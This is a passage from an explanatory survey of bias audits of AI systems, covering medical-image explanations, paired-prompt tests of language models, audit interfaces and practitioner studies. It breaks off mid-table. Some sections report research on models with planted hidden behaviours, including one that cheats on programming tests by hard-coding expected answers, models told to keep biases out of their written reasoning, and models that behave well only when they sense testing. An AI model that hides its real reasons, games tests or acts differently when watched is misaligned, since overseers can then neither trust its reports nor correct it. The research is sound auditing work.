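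The panel then looked at where the images came from. A screening programme had collected them and referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Charts of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this explanation. Hiding the direction had shown that the first explanation was wrong. Auditors could do the same for every feature by asking experts to predict the direction before they see it.

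Such a prediction is a useful test only if the explanation rules out one direction. The panel thought a link between X-ray exposure and abnormality came from portable machines, which hospitals use for sicker patients and which produce images of more variable quality. The paper's results link abnormality to over-exposed images, but its abstract and discussion link it to under-exposed ones, and the explanation about portable machines could fit either.

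The dermatology audit's findings about hair have a similar problem. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, the audit's senior co-author, suggests that a classifier might associate hair with melanoma because many melanomas in its training images were on hairy skin. But for dermatoscope images, the audit mostly found that hair was associated with benign predictions, which could be explained by supposing that many benign moles were on hairy skin. Counting the hairy images in the training data would be a better guide than either explanation.

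Experts may also disagree with each other. DeGrave and colleagues measured how well each dermatologist agreed with each classifier, but not how well the dermatologists agreed with each other. Their score averages the two dermatologists' observations, so if one noted hair in 40 of 100 pairs and the other in none, the score would be 20%, the same as if each had noted it in 20.

Lang and colleagues' software found 42 features across the eight tasks, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert in each field chose them, partly for being clear and physiologically plausible. This is sensible when looking for new medical signs, but it could remove the strange shortcuts that auditors most need to find. The experts could see some changes but could not describe or explain them. DeGrave notes that networks can predict a patient's race from medical scans, that researchers have found no clear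 basis for this ability, and that people may find the features involved difficult to recognise.

### Filling gaps in the training data

When an audit traces a problem to groups missing from the training data, such as patients with dark skin, the best remedy is to collect more examples from those groups. If that isn't practical, developers can generate artificial ones. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical knowledge improves this process. The study had 35 participants, who were doctors, nurses and other health workers, and used a table of 4,303 diabetes records rather than images.

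Here bias meant that some groups had too few records. The researchers measured this with

$$\text{representation rate} = \frac{\text{records in the group}}{\text{records in the largest group}}$$

so a group with 150 records has a rate of 0.3 if the largest group has 500. Participants looked for groups with low rates and told a generative model which kinds of patients to add. They then corrected or deleted impossible records, such as an obese patient with a body mass index below 18, and retrained the diabetes model.

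Representation improved for 31 of the 35 participants, by about 4% on average. Accuracy rose for 24 and fell for none. Participants who raised accuracy had made more corrections to diagnostic measures such as blood sugar, which suggests that their medical knowledge helped. Doctors improved representation more than the other groups did.

Average accuracy was also 1.3% higher than with an automated method, but this comparison favoured the participants. The automated method was designed only to maximise representation, while participants were told to protect accuracy and could retrain the model several times. The study had no group without medical training, and overall accuracy does not show whether predictions improved for the groups that had been missing.

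Even with expert supervision, artificial records contained more errors and needed more correction when participants requested many more records than a group originally had. A very small group gives a generative model little to learn from, which was also why the retinal software failed to draw severe disease.

### Explanations in everyday clinical work

Most clinicians who use a model will never take part in an audit. They need explanations that help them with the individual patient they are seeing. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used heat maps or similar methods, and only five used counterfactual images.

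The review concludes that heat maps often improve clinicians' opinions of an AI system but rarely improve their diagnoses in well-controlled studies. In one hospital emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while treating patients but did not change their diagnoses. Explanations that used medical concepts or examples, a category that includes counterfactual images, had more promising results.

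The evidence for counterfactual images is still thin. The strongest study randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two other types of explanation. Those with counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction, but they were not medical experts. Greater trust is also undesirable if the model is biased. Across the review, 31 studies had a high risk of bias in their methods, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians.

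Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting a model's mistakes. Explanations helped in two studies and made the problem worse in two, while the other two studies had null or mixed results. In one of the studies where explanations helped, clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, they saw similar past cases. Both designs gave clinicians something to compare, as the pairs of images did for the dermatologists. However, these two studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

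## Finding bias in language models with paired prompts and internal tools

Text is much easier to alter than photographs of skin, for which the dermatologists needed special software. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, process résumés and loan applications as text, so an auditor can change the name on one, submit both versions and compare the decisions.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

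Suppose a bank tests a language model on 1,000 loan applications. It submits each one twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B, and changes nothing else. The table shows invented results.

| | Approved with group B name | Refused with group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with group A name | 400 | 10 |
| Refused with group A name | 20 | 570 |

The model approves 41% of applications with group A names and 42% with group B names. McNemar's test shows whether this gap could be due to chance. In 970 pairs, both versions got the same decision, which says nothing about which name the model favours, so the test sets them aside. If the names made no systematic difference, each of the other 30 pairs would be equally likely to favour either group, like a coin toss. With $b$ for the number of pairs that favour one group and $c$ for the number that favour the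 other, the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|20-10|-1)^2}{30} = 2.7$$

Chance alone produces values above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 2.7 is not convincing evidence of bias. If the bank tested 10,000 applications and got the same proportions, the counts would be 200 and 100 and the result would be 32.7. The gap would still be one percentage point, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation for it. Detecting small biases therefore takes thousands of pairs.

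Swapping names can also miss bias that operates through proxies, such as postal district. If a model refuses everyone in postal district 7, it refuses both versions of every application from there, so the test shows no difference. An auditor would need a second set of pairs that differ in the district.

### From job advertisements to language models

Economists developed this method to study employers. In the best-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés (described in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

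Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models a similar test. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they created four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked the model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points (McNemar's test statistic of about 186). None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results lost significance after correcting for the number of models tested.

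The effect of a name can be larger than the gap between groups. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.0-point gap, gave different decisions in 15% of all pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out. An applicant might reasonably object to a decision that depended on their name, even if neither group was disadvantaged on average.

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training that companies use to make models behave acceptably reversed the earlier bias. They did not test this explanation, and their study included only one model from 2023.

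*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the change was so simple. Although published in April 2026, it comes from a 2024 thesis and covers older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Across all the models, women were already about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé.

Gerszberg and colleagues varied the names or pronouns on 120 résumés and asked language models, in separate questions, how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. The models generally rated women as more qualified, but most recommended paying them less. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, but reached 11 cents for one model in consulting.

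### How the rest of the prompt changes the result

A model that passes a simple test may still be biased in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when they gave models short hiring prompts that told them not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its website. With Meta's details, one model's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all their tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

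Karvonen and Marks suspected that the emphasis on diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but the bias remained after they removed those phrases. When they asked three commercial models to reason step by step before answering, the racial bias disappeared. It returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor would have had trouble predicting any of this, so it is safest to test the exact prompt the employer uses.

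Random variation can also look like bias, because many models give slightly different answers to the same prompt. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that changing demographic details in CVs altered shortlists about as much as rerunning the models did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, changing those details had less effect than rerunning the model. A fair test therefore needs a third set of results, from resubmitting the original applications unchanged.

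*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who wrote down their analysis plan before changing names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

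### Searching for biases nobody had listed

All these studies tested traits that the researchers already suspected. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that proposes the traits itself. It also checks whether the model under test cites them in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The software works as follows:

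1. It sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes traits that might affect a decision, without seeing any of the decisions.
2. For each trait, the language model writes instructions for strengthening it and for removing it. The software uses these to create pairs. Another model checks the pairs for unintended changes, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed traits.
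3. The software collects the tested model's reasoning on the original applications and drops any trait that the reasoning cites as a factor more than 30% of the time.
4. It submits pairs based on about 200 applications, then doubles the number at each further stage. After each stage, it looks at the pairs with different decisions and drops the trait if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them.
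5. It applies McNemar's test to the traits that remain.

Testing many traits creates false alarms, as in the subgroup searches described earlier. The software therefore divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of traits (a Bonferroni correction). For 50 traits, the threshold becomes 0.1%, and the McNemar value has to exceed about 10.8 instead of 3.84. The early stages have even stricter thresholds, because repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. The software also abandons traits that are unlikely to reach significance. Together, these stopping rules cut the cost by about a third.

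Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the biases missing from the models' reasoning, and its last column gives the increase in acceptance rates in percentage points.

| Task | Favoured trait | Models affected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black, or a name suggesting it | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
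| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic or racial minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The gender and race results agree with what Karvonen and Marks found on the same résumés, although the effects are smaller. The language results are the best argument for an automatic search, because an auditor with a list of protected groups would probably not have tested formal writing. Formal writing is a weak predictor of whether someone will repay a loan, and it could act as a proxy for education or class.

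About a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. All the résumés were for software engineering jobs, and the preference for women might differ for nursing or company director jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence on a decision, so someone still has to judge whether a given influence is unfair.

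To test the software on known biases, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain traits. In half of the 80 cases, they also told it to leave the trait out of its reasoning. The software found 34 of these 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. But the researchers supplied the traits, so the test doesn't show how often the software's first step would fail to propose the right one.

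### What the written reasoning leaves out

In one loan example, the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version, with the explanation that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the other, treating the same debts as less important than a good credit record. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so a loan officer who read only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

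Karvonen and Marks looked for such omissions in cases where they knew the name had affected the decision. They took 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's race or gender in an earlier test, read the model's reasoning, and found that none of it acknowledged either trait.

The medical program MYCIN explained its answers using a record of the rules it had applied. A chain of thought looks similar, but it is more text from the same network and need not include everything that influenced the answer. Asking for reasoning sometimes removed the bias, so the reasoning can affect the answer. An auditor can take a bias stated in the reasoning seriously, but should not treat the absence of one as evidence of fairness.

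A model can write about race more often without being more biased. For one race-related trait, Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the subject in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The software counts such a dismissal as citing the trait, so it can filter out a trait that did bias the decision. An auditor who wants to find all biases, rather than only unmentioned ones, should keep the results for the filtered traits.

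### Comparing queries with internal tools

An internal tool for finding bias is useful only if it helps an investigator reach the right conclusion. One reason to look at a model's activations is that the model's own account can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues also argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against a model that deceives its developers.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 language models with known hidden behaviours, planting each of 14 behaviours in four models. Most of the behaviours were not biases against groups of people, but some were biases in a broader sense, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or being more positive towards researchers from one company.

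The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if at least one was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
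| Chat and a query tool that the investigator operates itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a query tool with a helper model that writes varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and an internal tool that pushes activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best query tool prompted the target to continue text outside the usual chat format. Internal tools helped most on one group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best query tools did better there too. Sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of internal features described earlier, helped little on average.

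In one case, a dictionary pointed to features about AI regulation and criticism of governments. The investigator then asked about AI policy and found the hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 when it could only chat. With two of the query tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, the dictionary showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Clinicians also had difficulty using the heat maps of the biased pneumonia model.

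The comparison does not prove that internal information is less valuable. The successful query tools relied heavily on a helper model, and the same query methods gave no advantage without one. A stronger investigator might also make better use of a dictionary. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) later reported a 59% success rate on the same models with an add-on that trains a model to describe behaviours it has learned. The next-best method in its comparison reached 53%, and the best internal tool reached 44%.

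AuditBench also provides little information about false alarms, because it allows ten guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones. False alarms can be a serious problem for query-based audits. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used a language model to question 32 models trained on patient data. The language model found planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed the researchers' checks. A hospital would need to check each reported problem before acting on it.

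### Behaviours that nobody planted

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a tool should find, but the method of planting affects how easily the tool can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in several ways and made sure that the resulting models showed them about equally often. The success of internal tools still varied greatly, and was often lower when the planting resembled ordinary training.

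In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied altered medical models with biases such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. How well an investigator found these biases depended on how closely the models still resembled the original in ability and style. A tool's high score may therefore partly reflect how the researchers built the test.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied odd behaviours that models already had instead of planting new ones. The true causes of these behaviours are unknown, so the researchers judged each explanation by whether it helped someone predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt.

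For example, when the model Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of computer code that picks a random number, it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" in the code may have caused the mistake. To test this, the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b", and only 1 of 30 answers was wrong.

They collected many such changes. A change counted as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Another language model had to predict which changes would be effective. It always had the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of three internal tools. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in ordinary language.

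None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the main models studied, and this was true of predictors from all three companies. The tools often picked up both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues think internal tools looked better in earlier tests because those tests used planted behaviours. A planted behaviour can leave traces of a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it stand out. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, where the investigator can already see it. The researchers therefore doubt that success with planted behaviours will carry over to natural ones.

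Supporters of internal tools might reply that the tools are meant to suggest causes, which researchers can then test in other ways. But Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and in each case a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

However, their test covers only tools that read activations. The predictor could not change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The behaviours were also not mainly about how models treat different groups. To test for a suspected hiring bias, an auditor can change the applicant's name and see whether the result changes. Internal tools would be more valuable for questions that no change to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaves well only because its activations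 encode that it is being tested, but the tools' accuracy is also hardest to check on those questions.

### Reducing bias by changing activations

Internal methods have done better at correcting a known bias. Karvonen and Marks used artificial texts about different groups of people to find directions associated with race and gender, using the same subtraction as in concept tests.

If $v$ is the model's activations at one layer, $u$ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit is

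$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Suppose the averages for two racial groups lie at 1 and 3 along this direction, so the midpoint is 2. If one applicant's activations lie at 2.8 and another's at 1.1, both move to 2 and stay the same in every other direction. This change applies at every layer and to every word or part of a word the model processes.

In the realistic hiring tests, the edit usually reduced the differences between groups to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no revealing names but mentioned a historically Black college, which had itself caused differences. This suggests that the direction captured something more general than a list of names. The changed decisions show that the direction affected the output.

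The edit had little effect on average interview rates in tests without bias. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5 points or less for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. A simpler edit, which removed the direction instead of moving everyone to the midpoint, left some models unable to give valid answers. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. The method requires access to a model's activations, so they could not apply it to the commercial models in their study.

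An auditor could use a similar direction to measure bias instead of removing it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes moving a model's activations along a direction for a trait such as gender and measuring how much the output changes. This works like the paired-prompt test, except that the auditor changes the trait inside the model instead of in the prompt.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported more mixed results with features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias or politics, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Moderate changes did little harm to the model's general abilities, but larger ones could make it unusable.

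Strengthening either of two features, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested. But strengthening the "gender bias awareness" feature increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature about opposition to abortion changed answers on immigration more than the immigration feature did. A feature's label therefore doesn't reliably indicate the effect of strengthening it. In a small comparison, changing the prompt was about as precise as changing the features.

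Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because they derived their directions from the groups they wanted the model to treat alike, while Anthropic selected features by their labels. But the two studies used different models and tests of bias, so they don't show which method is better. The unexpected effect on age bias is a reason to repeat paired-prompt tests after any internal edit, including tests for traits the edit wasn't meant to affect.

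## Audit interfaces and what practitioners say about using them

Testing a model with thousands of paired prompts or editing its activations takes programming skill. Audit interfaces let users run simpler checks by choosing groups, changing cases and looking at charts. Most need only black-box access, so they work for rule sets as well as neural networks.

### Five kinds of interface

An audit dashboard shows a model's errors for each group. A reviewer at a bank, for example, could pick a column such as sex or age and compare how often the model wrongly refused applicants in each group. Fairlearn, a free toolkit that Microsoft Research first developed, used to include a dashboard, but its developers no longer work on that dashboard.

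A what-if editor lets the user open a single case, change a value such as an applicant's income, and run the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free editor from Google that also includes a dashboard and several types of chart.

Other interfaces plot how the score changes as one input rises or falls. Gamut does this for additive models, whose curves can be drawn directly. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) studied professional data scientists using Gamut and found that the participants had different reasons for wanting to understand a model and often had to choose between a simple explanation and a complete one.

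Subgroup finders help users search for groups that a model treats badly. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues built FairVis in 2019 to find bias against people who belong to two or more groups at once, such as older women. Users can define groups themselves or look through those the software suggests. The number of possible groups grows quickly as users combine more columns. Ten columns with four values each give 720 groups based on two columns and 7,680 based on three. In a sample of 500 people, a three-column group would have about eight members on average, too few to distinguish bias from chance.

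Finally, some tools let the people a system affects submit their own test cases. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for programs that generate images from text. Users compare the images from two prompts side by side, read what other users have found, and report anything they consider harmful. Other users can then discuss and check the report.

### A session with the What-If Tool

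Wexler and colleagues illustrate their tool with US census data on 500 people. A neural network and a linear model both predict whether each person earns at least $50,000 a year.

The session starts with a chart that shows each person as a dot, placed according to the two models' scores. The models agree on people whose dots are near the diagonal. The user clicks on a dot far from the diagonal, which represents a person the linear model classifies as a high earner and the network does not. A panel lists this person's details, including a capital gain of $3,411, and the network's score of 0.336. When the user changes the gain to $20,000 and runs the models again, the network's score rises to 0.991 and the models agree.

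Next, the user asks for the most similar person whom the network classifies as a high earner. The tool labels this person a "counterfactual", although they are someone else in the data rather than an altered copy of the original person. The match is slightly younger, works longer hours and has no capital gain, which is puzzling because raising the original person's capital gain had also changed the prediction to "high earner".

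A plot of the network's score against capital gains explains it. The network treats a small gain as a sign of low income, a large one as a sign of high income, and a gain of zero as weak evidence either way. About 90% of people in the data have no gain. By default the plot uses ten evenly spaced values. If gains run up to $100,000, those values would be about $11,000 apart, so a user interested in gains near $3,411 would need to choose a narrower range.

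To look for bias, the user can divide people by sex in the dashboard. Both models predict high income for a much larger share of men than women, and more of the men in the data do have high incomes. The user can have the tool equalise the predicted shares. It then raises the score men need for a high-income prediction and lowers the score women need, without changing either model.

The search for a similar person is less suited to finding sex bias, because of how the tool measures similarity:

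$$\text{distance} = \sum_{\text{numbers}} \frac{|\text{difference}|}{\text{standard deviation}} \;+ \sum_{\text{categories that differ}} P(\text{two random people match})$$

The sample has 339 men and 161 women, so two random people have the same sex about 56% of the time, and a difference in sex adds 0.56 to the distance. With ten equally common occupations, a difference in occupation would add only 0.1. The tool would therefore tend to pick someone with a different job before someone of a different sex. A reviewer who wants to know whether sex matters should edit that value directly.

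Wexler and colleagues first hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool, but most users had experience with machine learning, partly because the tool requires a trained model and a dataset.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

The best-known studies of how professionals use audit interfaces date from 2018 to 2024. They are now old and contain little about large language models, but they show how people work with charts that are still common.

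Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model of census incomes. Six had plots of an additive model, and five had SHAP charts, which score each input's contribution, for a model made of many decision trees. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. They asked questions that pointed towards the faults and gave participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

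| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, too old for a model in use today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

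The false ages produced an obvious spike at age 38 in the plot. One participant pointed it out and then accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, researchers showed about half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they considered it about as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to mention suspicions about it.

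People who used additive-model plots answered more questions correctly and found the task less demanding than people who used SHAP charts. This is evidence in favour of readable models, although the two tools explained different models. But the additive plots did not make people significantly more likely to voice suspicions. Fewer than 6% of all participants could accurately explain the scores on charts for single decisions, and fewer than 2% could explain those on charts for the whole model.

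Many participants also thought the tools could do things they can't, such as check automatically for social bias. One looked at the SHAP charts and concluded that the model showed little ethnic or gender bias, although another input could have been a proxy for either trait. Another, using the same type of chart, noticed that marital status was the most important input and asked whether a lender should favour married people.

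### Trying out fairness toolkits

Two years later, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, gave 11 practitioners records of about 650 Portuguese students and asked them to build a model that would identify students who needed tutoring, then use Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360 to make it fairer. All 11 had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before.

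Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive input, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive inputs. None of the seven considered whether other inputs might be proxies for the sensitive ones. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through the implications of choosing a particular fairness measure or set of sensitive inputs. The choice of measure matters because measures can conflict, and AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 of them.

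Seven participants had planned to build models that predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better.

Participants liked Fairlearn's dashboard. Some said it let them scan for problems quickly, and others thought it would help them convince managers. Participants were using the toolkits for the first time and had only about half an hour to explore them, so experienced users might make fewer of these mistakes.

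Personal experience sometimes helped more than software. One participant, a former teacher, worried about the columns for parents' jobs because teachers may expect more from children with educated parents.

### Audits by affected people

A company's own staff may lack the experience to recognise some kinds of bias. For example, the WeAudit paper describes earlier research in which people with disabilities reviewed computer-generated images and noticed that they mostly showed disabled people as sad, lonely wheelchair users. Comparing error rates would not reveal this bias, because it lies in how the images portray a group.

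Before building WeAudit, its designers watched 11 members of the public test an image generator. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected that the model associated certain objects with certain people, and tried the same prompt with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added in turn, an informal paired-prompt test. Participants found more to comment on when their prompts involved places, jobs or hobbies they knew, but most did not think of using such prompts until the researchers suggested it.

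The designers then had 45 people use WeAudit for three weeks and showed their reports to 10 industry practitioners, who found the reports useful and could imagine using the system at work. The study did not compare WeAudit with a simpler tool, so it doesn't show how much the interface contributed.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes a project to design audit tools with teachers in Hawai'i, and reports that supporting users like them is still a challenge. Companies often recruit testers through general crowdsourcing sites, which may not produce the best results.

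### Auditing with help from a language model

Language models can now help people write tests. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses them to help audit chatbots that recommend products to shoppers. One AI agent suggests test scenarios, another points out possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafts a report. The human auditor decides what to test, what counts as a failure and what to submit.

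Seventy-one people audited a chatbot both with and without this help. On average, 4.0% of their attempts to make the chatbot fail succeeded without help, compared with 14.2% with help. They also tried a wider range of attacks when they had help.

The suggestions influenced what people tried next and sometimes narrowed their search. Auditors often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with few changes. This could be a particular problem in bias audits, because a language model may share the blind spots of the model it is helping to test and lead auditors to overlook the same stereotypes.

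Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on the reports. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They pointed out that someone would have to test and maintain the auditing agents themselves.

### Whether people find more bias with these tools

Users can report that an interface is confusing or too slow for their work, but their opinions can't establish whether it helps people find more bias, because they can't report a bias they overlooked. Kaur and colleagues' 11 participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average, yet noticed fewer than half of the problems. In the larger survey, more confident participants tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but people can read a chart correctly and still accept a suspicious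 pattern.

Success stories have a similar weakness. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher who noticed that one input's plot was flat. An undetected software bug had kept that input from reaching the model for some time. The tool clearly helped here, but the example comes from the tool's designers and doesn't show how often people use it and miss something.

Experiments with deliberately biased models would be a better test, but few evaluations of these interfaces come close to that. According to *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), most evaluations test how easy a tool is to use and neglect whether it changes how people develop AI. Park and colleagues compared audits with and without their agents, but they counted failures of many kinds and did not measure bias separately.

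### Obstacles that auditors describe

Even a good interface is of little use to an auditor who can't get the data to put into it. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people, mostly in North America, who audit AI systems or build tools for audits. Difficulty getting data was one of their most frequent complaints. Before granting access, companies often ask auditors what they plan to test, which gives the companies a chance to prepare. One auditor said companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology.

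Auditors can instead collect data from outside the company, for example by creating fake user accounts or asking real users to share what they see. Their data collection software often breaks when a website changes, and they may face legal action for violating the site's terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising in this way. Still, one journalist preferred working from outside, because the outputs are what affect people and a company can limit what an insider sees.

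Missing demographic data is another obstacle. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners in 25 product teams and surveyed 267. Many teams did not know the race or sex of individual users, so they couldn't have filled in a dashboard of errors by group. Some had figures for a whole school or region, but these can mislead if, for example, only a school's gifted students use the product.

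One team trained a model to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use the guesses, which were unreliable. Interviewees worried that such a model could introduce its own bias and would need an audit too.

Other teams did not know which groups to check. An interviewee who worked on general-purpose machine learning tools gave the example of automated essay marking, where being a native speaker might matter more than the usual categories. Several teams learned about problems only from customers or the press, or when, in one engineer's words, "someone raises hell online". About half of the survey's respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

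A team that finds a bias may still not know how to remove it. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees often struggled to find the cause, especially when they considered the model a black box. Readable rules might help here, as they did when McDermott traced XCON's mistakes to particular rules, though a bias spread over many rules would be harder to trace. The most common remedy was to collect more training data, but teams often had to guess how much they needed. One developer said it could take two weeks to find out whether a guess was right.

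Sometimes the simplest fix was outside the model. One team's image-captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". Other fixes drew objections. When a search team tried to include people other than white men in image results for "CEO", many users considered the change manipulative.

External auditors have the added problem that they usually depend on someone else to make the fix. Of the 390 audit tools that Ojewale and colleagues classified, 116 measured or explained a model's performance, but only 13 helped people campaign for changes and two helped them communicate their findings. (*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives a later total of 435.) Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which over 65% said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems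 by a set date.

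## Audits of rule-based and learned systems in use

In the experiments described earlier, researchers gave people a model and asked them questions about it. In a school, hospital or welfare office, someone has to decide to examine the system, get the data and persuade the organisation to act. Audits of real systems can record whether anyone took these steps, how long they took and what happened to the people affected.

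| System | Type of model | How possible bias came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions at a London medical school | Hand-written scoring program | Two lecturers reported it |
| Welfare checks in Amsterdam | Additive model with 15 inputs | The city compared errors by group |
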